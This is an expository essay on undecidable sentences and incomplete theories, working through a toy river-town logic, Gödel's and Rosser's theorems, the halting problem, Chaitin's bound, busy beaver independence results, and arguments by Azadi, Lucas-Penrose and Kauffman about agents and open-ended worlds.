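# Undecidable disjunctions and incomplete theories: why a finite theory cannot settle every truth about a changing world

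## What it means for a theory to leave a question open

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Some theories settle every question that can be stated in their vocabulary, but many do not. When a theory leaves a question open, it proves some statement "A or B" without proving either A or B. Such a statement is called an undecidable disjunction. The standard example is "A or not A", which is provable in ordinary logic for every A.

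In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, the economists Devereaux and Koppl (2024) say that an observer's theory leaves a question open when there is a truth about the world that the theory cannot prove. Their observer lives in an economy that keeps producing new kinds of things, and must resolve such questions by means other than deduction.

### Languages, theories and proofs

A small river town has a road out, a bridge and a ferry. A language consists of basic words and a grammar for combining them. Here the basic words are three letters, R for "the road is open", B for "the bridge is open" and F for "the ferry runs", and the grammar supplies "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". ("Or" allows for both.) A sentence is any combination that the facts make true or false, such as "R", "not F" or "R and not B". This language has no word for lateness, so it cannot express that the ferry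 is late.

A state of the world makes each of the three basic facts true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. "R and F" is true in the two states where the road is open and the ferry runs, and false in the other six.

The town's theory has two axioms. "R or B" means that the town never closes the road and the bridge on the same day. "If B then F" means that the ferry runs whenever the bridge is open, say because one crew looks after both.

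A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so someone who doesn't know what the letters mean could still check it. The argument for "R or F" starts from the axiom "R or B". If R holds, then so does "R or F". If B holds, then F does by the other axiom, and "R or F" follows again. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation.

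A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The town's theory is consistent, since all three routes could be open at once, which would make both axioms true. Adding both "not R" and "not B" would make it inconsistent. It would then be useless, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A sound theory proves only true sentences, so whether a theory is sound depends on the world as well as on the axioms. Suppose the ferry's engine fails on a day when the bridge is open. The theory is still consistent, but "if B then F" is now false, so the theory is unsound.

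A complete theory is a consistent theory that proves or refutes every sentence in its language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists substantial examples from mathematics, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, the arithmetic of the real numbers, and Euclidean geometry. The town's theory is incomplete because it proves neither R nor "not R".

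Logicians also call rules of proof "complete", and Sorbonne Université's lecture notes *Theories, Models, and Completeness* warn students not to confuse the two uses. The rules of classical logic are sound, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains, because no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. They are also complete, because every valid argument has a deduction. Together, this means that a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every state that the axioms allow. In the river town, we can therefore find out what the theory proves by inspecting states instead of searching for proofs.

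### Completeness and undecidable disjunctions

If a theory proves A or proves B, then it also proves "A or B", as Salehi (2014) notes for theories in general in *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon*. The converse can fail. A theory may prove "A or B" without proving either A or B, and "A or B" is then called an undecidable disjunction. For a consistent theory in classical logic, the converse holds for every A and B if and only if the theory is complete. Kramer (2012) calls this result well known and gives a short proof in *Logic of Negation-Complete Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Epistemic Deciders)*.

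If a complete theory proves "A or B", it also proves at least one of A and B. If it does not prove A, then by completeness it proves "not A", and B follows from "A or B" and "not A".

Suppose instead that the theory proves at least one side of every disjunction it proves, and take any sentence A. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, so the theory proves "A or not A". By assumption, it then proves A or proves "not A". Since A could have been any sentence, the theory is complete.

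Suppose a theory proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. It cannot refute A, because it would then prove B, and likewise it cannot refute B. Both are therefore undecidable (or independent) sentences, meaning sentences in the theory's language that it neither proves nor refutes. Conversely, every undecidable sentence A gives the undecidable disjunction "A or not A". So a theory has undecidable disjunctions exactly when it has undecidable sentences.

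Excluded middle matters here because intuitionistic logic, which drops it as a general law, proves a disjunction only if it proves one of the sides, as Kramer points out. Intuitionistic logic still leaves many sentences undecided. With no axioms about roads, for example, it proves neither R nor "not R". *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) uses the field's term "prime theory" for a set of formulas that is closed under deduction and contains at least one side of every disjunction in it. In classical logic, a consistent theory is prime exactly when it is complete.

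### The river town, counted

The two axioms rule out half of the eight states.

| Road open | Bridge open | Ferry runs | Do the axioms allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no: breaks "if B then F" |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no: breaks "if B then F" |
| no | no | yes | no: breaks "R or B" |
| no | no | no | no: breaks "R or B" |

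Three letters can form infinitely many sentences, but most of them are rewordings of one another. Two sentences are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same states, as "if B then F" and "F or not B" are. The set of states in which a sentence is true therefore determines the sentence up to equivalence. Each of the eight states is either in that set or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sentences, no two of them equivalent.

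The theory proves a sentence if the sentence is true in all four allowed states. Such a sentence can be true or false in each of the four excluded states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. The theory refutes a sentence if the sentence is false in all four allowed states, and there are 16 of these for the same reason. The remaining 224 sentences, including R, B and F, are true in some allowed states and false in others, so the theory leaves them open.

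Suppose the road is closed, the bridge is open and the ferry runs. Half of the 256 sentences, 128, are true in that state. The theory proves 16 of them, and the other 112 are true but unprovable. Each of the four allowed states has 112 such sentences, though not the same ones. This is half of the 224 open sentences because open sentences come in pairs, A and "not A", and exactly one member of each pair is true.

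For a sound theory, the truths it cannot prove match its undecidable disjunctions of the form "A or not A" one for one. This match does not hold for an unsound theory, because such a theory can refute a truth. For example, on the day the engine fails, "B and not F" is true, but the town's theory refutes it.

Disjunctions of the form "A or not A" are a small minority of the undecidable ones. The axiom "R or B" is itself undecidable, because the theory proves it but proves neither R nor B. "R or F", from the proof above, is another. Within the four allowed states, 25 pairs of sentences cover all four together, though neither sentence does alone. Each pair has 16 × 16 = 256 variants that differ only in the excluded states, so this theory, with two axioms about three facts, has 6,400 undecidable disjunctions.

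Each thing a traveller sees becomes a new axiom and rules out the states that conflict with it, which leaves fewer sentences open. If k states remain, the theory proves 2⁸⁻ᵏ sentences, refutes as many and leaves the rest open. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| What the traveller has to go on | States left | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 1 | 1 | 254 |
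| the two axioms | 4 | 16 | 16 | 224 |
| the ferry runs | 3 | 32 | 32 | 192 |
| the bridge is open | 2 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| the road is closed | 1 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

The open set shrinks slowly at first and is empty after the last observation. This traveller asked in a poor order. Someone who checks the bridge first always needs exactly two observations. If the bridge is open, the ferry is running and only the road is in doubt. If the bridge is closed, the road must be open and only the ferry is in doubt. A single lucky observation can also be enough. If the ferry is idle, the bridge is closed and the road is therefore open, which settles all 256 sentences.

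One can also complete a theory without observing the world. Salehi describes the standard procedure, which goes through the sentences of the language one at a time, adding each sentence if it is consistent with the theory so far and adding its negation if it is not. The result is always consistent and complete. In the river town, the procedure picks one of the four allowed states, depending only on the order of the sentences. Each state gives a complete theory, but only one of the four theories is sound.

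An agent would like a complete theory that is also true. For any given state, the set of all sentences true in that state is such a theory, though it is hard to obtain. The notes from Sorbonne Université prove its completeness in a few lines. If a sentence is missing from the set, it is false in that state, so its negation is true there and belongs to the set.

### Three reasons for a gap

Every gap so far in the theory of the river town exists because nobody has looked yet. The language can express the question and the question has a true answer, but the theory lacks an axiom that settles it. Such gaps are ordinary and easy to repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dropping an axiom from a complete theory. Unless the axiom was redundant, the remaining theory is incomplete, and putting the axiom back makes it complete again.

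A theory can also miss a truth because its language has no word for something. Suppose the traveller has settled all three facts about the road, the bridge and the ferry, and the town then opens a cable car. Until the language has a word for the cable car, the theory is still complete, because it answers every sentence of its language. But it cannot express the fact that people can now leave town by cable car, and examining the other three routes more closely won't change that.

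Adding a letter C for "the cable car runs" to the language gives 16 states and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 inequivalent sentences. The old axioms and observations leave two states, one with C true and one with C false, so exactly half of the sentences, 32,768, are open. The theory was complete and is now incomplete, although it has kept all its axioms. This is an ordinary gap, which can be closed by checking whether the cable car runs. Some new words open no new questions. For example, if the townspeople adopt "passable" as shorthand for "R or B", the definition is added as an axiom and every sentence using the word has an equivalent in the old language.

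A theory can also leave a question open because proof itself has limits. A theory is mechanical if a computer program can list its axioms (logicians say recursively enumerable). By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent mechanical theory of a subject like the whole numbers under addition and multiplication leaves some sentence undecided. Adding that sentence as an axiom settles it, but the enlarged theory is also mechanical, so other sentences remain undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories "essentially incomplete". The river town doesn't face these limits because anyone can check its eight or sixteen states.

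An agent who can derive neither A nor "not A" cannot tell from that failure alone whether a single observation could settle A or whether no observation bears on it. Missing words are even harder to notice, because an agent who lacks a word cannot try and fail to derive sentences that use it.

### Undecidable sentences and undecidable problems

"Undecidable" has two meanings in this literature, which Poonen (2012) distinguishes in *Undecidable problems*. One applies to a single sentence relative to a particular theory. Poonen's example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it.

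In the other sense, an infinite family of yes-or-no questions is an undecidable problem if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. One example is the problem of determining whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers.

A single yes-or-no question can never be an undecidable problem, because either a program that prints "yes" and stops or one that prints "no" and stops answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

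A theory can also have undecidable sentences even though an algorithm can decide, for any sentence, whether the theory proves it. The town's theory leaves 224 sentences open, and checking eight states is enough to tell whether any given sentence is proved, refuted or open. Salehi gives an example in a language that can express general statements about things: a theory whose only axiom is that at most two things exist. It neither proves nor refutes that there is just one thing. An algorithm can still determine whether any sentence follows from the axiom, because it only has to examine worlds of one or two things.

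If a theory is both mechanical and complete, a program can settle any sentence A by generating proofs one after another until it finds a proof of A or a proof of "not A". Completeness guarantees that it will find one. Poonen runs this argument in reverse. He starts with an undecidable problem and a mechanical theory, and assumes that a program can translate each question in the problem into a sentence of the theory's language, so that a proof of the sentence means the answer is yes and a proof of its negation means the answer is no.

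If the theory proved or refuted every one of these sentences, searching for proofs would solve the problem, which no algorithm can do. At least one of the sentences is therefore undecidable in the theory. In fact, infinitely many must be, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could write their correct answers into the program as special cases, and the program would solve the problem.

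## The view that arithmetic alone leaves every mechanical theory with gaps

The traveller in the river town could close every gap by looking at a road, a bridge and a ferry. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that some theories cannot be completed in this way. Their gaps remain even if the world never changes and no words are missing from the language.

### Three conditions

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, states that a theory has an undecidable sentence if it is mechanical, consistent and contains basic arithmetic. All three conditions are needed. The set of all true sentences about the whole numbers is consistent and complete, but it is not mechanical. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it has no undecidable ones. The arithmetic of addition alone is complete, but it lacks multiplication.

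"Basic arithmetic" can be very weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Robinson arithmetic as the usual minimum, with seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Robinson arithmetic proves every correct calculation with particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, but not that x + y always equals y + x. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, adds induction, the principle that every number has a property if zero has it and the next number has it whenever a number does.

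The theorem also applies to a theory about something else if someone can translate Robinson arithmetic into the theory's language so that the seven axioms become provable. Set theory meets this condition, and so would a theory of a town or an economy that covers adding and multiplying numbers of any size.

### Building the sentence G

Let T be a theory that meets the three conditions. The proof replaces statements about T's proofs with statements about numbers, which T's language can express.

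Sentences of arithmetic can be coded as numbers. If the symbol "0" is assigned the number 1 and "=" the number 2, the sentence "0 = 0" has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, where the exponents of successive primes give the symbols in order. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from its code. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can be coded by the same method.

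Checking a proof is routine work that a computer can do. With the code in place, it becomes a calculation with numbers. Write Proof(m, n) for "m is the code of a proof, in T, of the sentence with code n". For any two particular numbers, T proves Proof(m, n) if it is true and refutes it if it is false. (If a program merely lists the axioms, a proof must also record how long the program ran before each axiom appeared, so that the check always finishes.)

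The provability predicate, Provable(n), is short for "there is a number m such that Proof(m, n)". If T proves a sentence, then T also proves that the sentence is provable, because it can verify the code of the actual proof. But if a sentence has no proof, T would have to rule out infinitely many numbers to show this, which it may be unable to do.

The last step is to construct a sentence that refers to its own code. A formula with a blank, such as "_ is even", becomes a sentence when a number fills the blank. Let f(n) be the code of the sentence formed by filling the blank in the formula with code n with n itself. A computer can calculate f, so T can express it. Let k be the code of the formula "not Provable(f(_))". Filling its blank with k gives the sentence "not Provable(f(k))", which is G. By the definition of f, f(k) is the code of G. T therefore proves that G holds if and only if no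 number is the code of a proof of G.

G is a statement of arithmetic, and its construction guarantees only that it is equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about the common description of G in popular accounts as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

### Why T neither proves nor refutes its undecidable sentence

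Suppose T proved G. The proof would have a code, and T could verify it, so T would prove Provable(code of G). But T would also derive "not Provable(code of G)" from G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This means that no number is the code of a proof of G, so G is true.

If T refuted G, it would prove that some number is the code of a proof of G. But G has no proof, so for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, T also proves that this number is not such a code. This is strange but not contradictory, since no single proof could go through all the numbers.

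Gödel used an extra assumption to rule out the case where T refutes its Gödel sentence G. A weaker form of that assumption, called 1-consistency, is enough. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with this property", where a computer can check whether a given number has the property. If T is 1-consistent, it does not refute G. But some consistent theories are not 1-consistent. If T is consistent, it does not prove G, so adding "not G" to T produces another consistent theory. This new theory proves a false sentence of the form above, namely that some number is the code of a proof of G in T.

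In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by choosing a different sentence, S. In T, S is equivalent to the statement that for every number that codes a proof of S, a smaller number codes a proof of "not S".

If T proved S, the proof would have a code m. Since T is consistent, no number would code a proof of "not S", and T could prove this for each of the finitely many numbers below m. T would then prove that m is a counterexample to S, and so prove "not S". If T instead proved "not S", that proof would have a code m. Since T is consistent, no number would code a proof of S, and T could prove this for each number up to m. T would then prove that any proof of S has a code larger than m, the code of a proof of "not S". This is what S states, so T would prove S. In both cases T would be inconsistent. Consistency alone therefore makes S undecidable in T, and "S or not S" is an undecidable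 disjunction of T.

### New axioms and new gaps

An agent can adopt G as an axiom. If T is sound, the enlarged theory, T₁, is also sound, because G is true. T₁ proves G in one line, which does not conflict with the theorem, since G concerns only proofs from the axioms of T. But T₁ is also mechanical, because a program can list G along with the other axioms. The construction therefore applies to T₁ too. Because provability in T₁ is a different property of numbers from provability in T, the construction yields a new sentence, G₁, that is undecidable in T₁.

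A program can also list the whole series G, G₁, G₂ and so on, so the theory that contains all of them is still mechanical and has an undecidable sentence of its own. A theory can avoid undecidable sentences only if no program can list its axioms, as with a theory that an agent approaches by endless revision.

Every truth is provable in some theory, if only one that has it as an axiom, so the theorem does not show that there is a truth no theory can prove.

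The second incompleteness theorem shows that if a consistent T contains somewhat more arithmetic, including some induction, it cannot prove its own consistency. This gap is more meaningful than G. With the added arithmetic, we can formalize in T the argument that a consistent T does not prove G, so T proves the sentence "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

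The theorem depends on expressing consistency in the natural way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that T can prove its "consistency" if we replace the ordinary notion of proof with Rosser's, which counts a proof only when no smaller number codes a proof of the negation.

A stronger theory can often supply the missing proof. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes how second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic. Each theory in the series proves the consistency of the one before it but cannot prove its own.

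### Programs that never stop

The halting problem provides another way to prove incompleteness, without a specially built sentence. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to the result that no algorithm can do this in every case.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program stops on any given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D receives its own text as input, it stops exactly when H answers that it doesn't. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H exists.

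Arithmetic can describe the run of a program with the same coding that describes proofs. For any program with its input built in, "this program stops" and "this program never stops" can therefore be written as sentences of arithmetic, called halting sentences. If a program does stop, even after a trillion steps, T can prove it by retracing the run, so the only difficult cases are programs that never stop.

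Poonen's argument from undecidable problems to undecidable sentences therefore applies. If a sound T proved "p never stops" for every program p that never stops, running p while searching through T's proofs would solve the halting problem. So for some program p that never stops, T cannot prove "p never stops". Because T is sound, it cannot prove "p stops" either, so the halting sentence is undecidable in T. This argument assumes more than Rosser's, because T's theorems about halting must be true and not merely consistent.

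If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a specific example of a truth T cannot prove. A program that searches through T's proofs and stops only if it finds a contradiction will run forever, but T cannot prove that it will.

Many ordinary mathematical statements are also halting sentences. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true exactly when a program that looks for exceptions never stops. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes such a program, which Adam Yedidia built as a Turing machine with 4,888 states. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its states are the internal settings that determine its next move.

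### From numbers to the world

The halting argument extends this result beyond mathematics to physical facts. Suppose the river town installs a computer at the ferry landing, with a lamp that lights if the program stops. The agent's theory describes the computer correctly, whichever program it runs.

If the theory could prove, for every program that never stops, that the lamp would stay dark, then searching for such a proof from the program's text while running the program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So there is some program for which the lamp stays dark forever but the agent cannot derive this, even after reading the whole program and inspecting the whole machine. "The lamp will never light" is then a true sentence about the town that the agent's theory cannot settle. This gap exists even though the town has produced nothing new and the theory has no mistaken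 axiom about the computer.

This argument requires a computer with unlimited memory that can run forever without breaking down. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible configurations. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. A finite check can therefore determine whether it stops, though the check may be enormously long.

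The argument also requires a question with no time limit, such as whether the lamp will ever light. The theory can settle whether the lamp will light within the first million steps, because those steps can be calculated. Seeing the lamp light settles the question with no time limit, but no finite period of darkness shows that it will never light.

### Chaitin's bound

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin gave a version of incompleteness about how briefly data can be described. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

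Chaitin's theorem states that for every consistent mechanical theory containing basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the theory never proves that any specific string has complexity greater than L. Only finitely many programs have at most L bits, so all but finitely many strings have complexity greater than L.

The argument uses a program that searches T's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity greater than L, and then prints that string. If the program takes 10,000 bits apart from the number L, and L is 11,000, the whole program is shorter than 10,100 bits, because writing down 11,000 takes few bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print a string that T had proved to have complexity above 11,000. The proved statement would be false, because a program shorter than 10,100 bits prints the string. The program's run could also be turned into a proof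 in T that the string has a short description, which would make T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore contains no proof that any string has complexity above 11,000.

An agent with this theory can record 20,000 coin tosses and be almost certain that no program of 11,000 bits or fewer prints the record, because there are fewer than 2¹¹⁰⁰¹ such programs and 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records. But the theory cannot prove that any particular record has no such program. The exact bound depends on the choice of programming language, so it is a poor measure of how strong a theory is.

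### Independent statements in mathematics

Gödel's sentence G is of little interest outside his proof. Mathematicians have since found statements that are undecidable in standard theories but interesting for other reasons.

Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, is that every sequence of whole numbers built in the following way eventually reaches 0. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. Then write that term in powers of 3, again including the exponents, replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1, and so on. The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence that starts from 4 continues with 26, 41, 60 and 83 and looks as if it will grow forever, but it reaches 0 after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

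Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each individual sequence, because a long enough calculation confirms it. Goodstein's proof of the general theorem uses infinite ordinal numbers, which go beyond what Peano arithmetic can handle.

Mathematicians are still finding examples of this kind. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof about the Laver function, which can be defined in a few lines of code. Its first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. If a very strong axiom of set theory called I3 holds, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the function has a value for every input.

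The busy beaver numbers connect natural examples with the halting problem. In 1962 Tibor Radó proposed a game, described in Quanta Magazine (2025), of finding the Turing machine of a given size that runs longest before stopping. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the number of steps the winning machine with n states takes, starting from a blank tape. Researchers have proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, was complete in July 2026.

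Anyone who knows BB(n) can settle the halting sentence of every n-state machine by running the machine for BB(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never stop. So no sound mechanical theory can prove all the busy beaver values, although each is a definite whole number.

Researchers have expressed this limit as a number of machine states for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. They build a machine that searches the proofs of ZF and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF proved the busy beaver value for machines of that size, it could prove that this machine never stops, and hence that ZF is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. In 2016 Aaronson announced a machine with 7,918 states whose behaviour ZF cannot settle, under reasonable assumptions about consistency. According to BusyBeaverWiki's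 *Logical independence*, the record has since fallen to 215 states, with a machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov from October 2026.

If ZF is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n of 215 or more. The smallest n for which it fails is in the range 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this n is at most 20, and a reader's comment on his *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* quotes a later suggestion of 7, 8 or 9.

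BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires settling a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Nobody has shown that ZF cannot settle this problem.

The limit for Peano arithmetic is at most 192. In November 2026 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine that stops if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations can reproduce the proofs of Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proved that the machine never stops, New Foundations would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

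### Whether the gaps must affect an agent's goals

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) calls an agent's internal model complete if it settles every truth about the environment that the agent needs to reach its goals. Citing Gödel's first theorem, Azadi concludes that any sufficiently complex agent with a finite capacity for representation will face truths relevant to its goals that its model cannot prove. This would rule out the possibility that such an agent never needs the sentences its theory leaves open.

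This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, which guarantees an undecidable sentence but does not guarantee that the sentence bears on anyone's goals. Suppose the traveller in the river town knows Peano arithmetic, has checked the road, the bridge and the ferry, and wants only to leave. The traveller's theory contains arithmetic and is mechanical and consistent, so it leaves some sentences about numbers undecided, but it still settles every question about the ways out of town.

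The argument must also assume that at least one of the unprovable truths is relevant to the goal. One way to ensure this is to give the agent a range of tasks whose success depends on whether arbitrary programs halt. An agent that could determine whether each task would succeed could then solve the halting problem.

Azadi's formal results assume this dependence. In one proof, Azadi matches the agent's internal states to those of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, uses the environment as the machine's tape, and defines the goal as the state in which the machine stops and accepts its input. In another, Azadi concludes that no algorithm can always predict whether an autonomous agent and its environment will reach a state with a certain property, which is again that the machine has stopped. For an agent built this way, halting sentences do concern success, but the proofs do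 not show that other agents have such goals.

The same results also depend on unlimited memory, but Azadi's definition of autonomy does not require it. Under that definition, an agent must have internal states that depend on more than the immediate input, act partly from those states, and be able to read from and write to its environment. A device with a few bits of memory could meet this definition in a town with eight states. An outside observer could predict its entire future by following a finite table of combined states until one repeated. Azadi's theorem that autonomy implies undecidability is therefore false of some agents that fit the definition. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded computational resources, while real systems have strict limits.

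### Minds and machines

People who follow Gödel's proof can often see that the sentence G is true, although the theory T does not prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, inferred from this that the human mind surpasses every machine.

Koellner explains why the inference fails. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true if T is consistent, and T can also prove this conditional if it contains enough arithmetic. To learn that G is true, a person must also know that T is consistent. Lucas and Penrose would need to show that an idealised human mind could know this for every consistent theory.

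Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that no number has a certain checkable property. If the hypothesis were false, Peano arithmetic could prove that a particular number has the property, which would refute the hypothesis. The combined theory is therefore consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true.

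When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether this theory was consistent. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the AI model Claude in November 2026, and that the Lean community certified it. Establishing that this one theory is consistent required a proof of a famous conjecture. A mind that could recognise every consistent theory as consistent could settle every statement of the same form, which no machine can do. An argument that assumes human minds have this ability already assumes its conclusion, that they can do something no machine can.

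Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the idealised human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical questions it can never settle, or both. William Reinhardt proved this disjunction in a formal system with axioms for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove. He also showed that the system cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine, because its axioms are consistent with the mind being a machine. Timothy Carlson later showed that the axioms are even consistent with the mind knowing that it is a machine. However, they rule out the mind knowing that any particular machine is equivalent to it.

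## The view that new kinds of things outrun any fixed vocabulary

Gödel's theorem concerns sentences that a theory can already express, but some people argue that there are also truths an agent has no words for. In their view, evolution, technology and markets keep producing new kinds of things, so no vocabulary chosen in advance is enough to describe what comes next. In such an open-ended world, a theory will eventually miss some truths even if its author has checked every fact that it can express.

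### Uses that nobody can list

In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) build their case on ordinary objects such as a screwdriver, whose number of uses they call indefinite. Someone can use a screwdriver to drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door shut, or can tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for a share of the catch. Some uses, such as shorting an electrical connection, were not possible in 1265, and nobody knows what uses people will find over the next thousand years. They argue that the number of uses is therefore not a particular number such as 17 or 213, and that we have no way to tell whether it is infinite.

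An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is a possible use of one thing to do another. According to the argument, nobody can list affordances in advance, they have no natural order that would make one use the "next" after another, and nobody can deduce one from another. For example, someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce that its corners will crack coconuts. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Kauffman uses these three properties to define "the indefinite".

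Kauffman is a theoretical biologist, and his favourite example is the swim bladder, which helps a fish stay at a given depth. Biologists believe it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. When water got into a lung, the ratio of air to water could indicate whether the fish was neutrally buoyant. A full account of how lungs supply oxygen would not have implied this second use. Similarly, feathers kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

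In physics, we can usually state all the possibilities in advance. Each billiard ball, for example, must be somewhere on the table with some momentum, and the laws of motion determine the path the balls take through these possibilities. Kauffman and Roli argue that for living things, the relevant variables include functions such as measuring buoyancy, and that new functions keep appearing, so "we do not even know what can happen".

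If they are right, probabilities don't help either. A gambler can assign probabilities to a die roll because he knows the die has six faces. Without a list of possible outcomes, nobody can assign them probabilities or estimate how wrong an approximate theory will be. By contrast, scientists can estimate the error even for a chaotic system, whose path is unpredictable in practice.

A vocabulary consists of words with meanings, and a list of strings doesn't supply those meanings. One could object that a computer can already print every string of letters up to any given length, and that the printout would include a description of every use anyone will ever find. Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar list, the Library of Babel in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which holds every possible 410-page book. The difference between one of these books and a random run of letters is the meaning a reader gives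 it, which depends on the reader's experience. A monk in 1265 who wrote out every string of letters would eventually have written "short circuit", but no reader could have connected the words with anything.

The paper also makes a bolder claim, that mathematics based on set theory cannot describe how new uses emerge. One of its reasons is that, by an axiom of set theory, two sets are identical when they have the same members, while nobody can prove once and for all which uses a screwdriver has. The claim does not follow from this, because the axiom states what makes two sets identical and doesn't require anyone to be able to find out what their members are. For example, the programs that never stop form a set, although no program can list them all. The members of a set also don't need a natural order.

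The argument about symbols is stronger. A mathematician can describe an endless string of digits because all ten digits are available from the start, but the words for uses that do not exist yet are not available in advance.

### Objections to Kauffman's argument

Kauffman also often argues from very large numbers. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made a new one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds since the universe began, they would have made about 10¹⁴⁰ by now, and making them all would take 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli print a smaller multiple, 10³⁷, but their own figures give 10¹²⁰.) So most complex things will never exist. But we can describe all the possible proteins of this length in a few words, as every string of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20.

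Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, makes this objection to an earlier version of the argument in Kauffman's *Investigations* (2000). Kauffman models a molecule as 100 tiny magnets that each point up or down, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. He counts every collection of configurations as a possible property, just as every collection of the river town's eight states corresponds to one of its 256 sentences. The number of properties is then 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, and no computer could work through them in the lifetime of the universe. Bugbee replies that a short description covers them all. Nobody can predict exactly when drops will fall from a chaotically dripping tap, but the answer will be a list of times, and the drops will not turn into another kind of thing.

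By the same reasoning, we can state the possibilities for the whole living world if we describe it as particles, with three numbers for each particle's position and three for its velocity. Bugbee thinks the real difficulty begins with purposes. Kauffman once wedged his computer's power cord into a crack in his table so that people who tripped on it would not unplug the machine. The crack's distance from the socket is just a number, but its usefulness for holding a cord is a different kind of fact that a list of distances does not contain.

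Bugbee believes a different argument, from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, can still support Kauffman's conclusion. Peirce held that possible properties form a continuum that no collection of separate items could exhaust, and that the properties we pick out depend partly on our own questions and interests. This defence depends on Peirce's metaphysics, which many readers will not accept.

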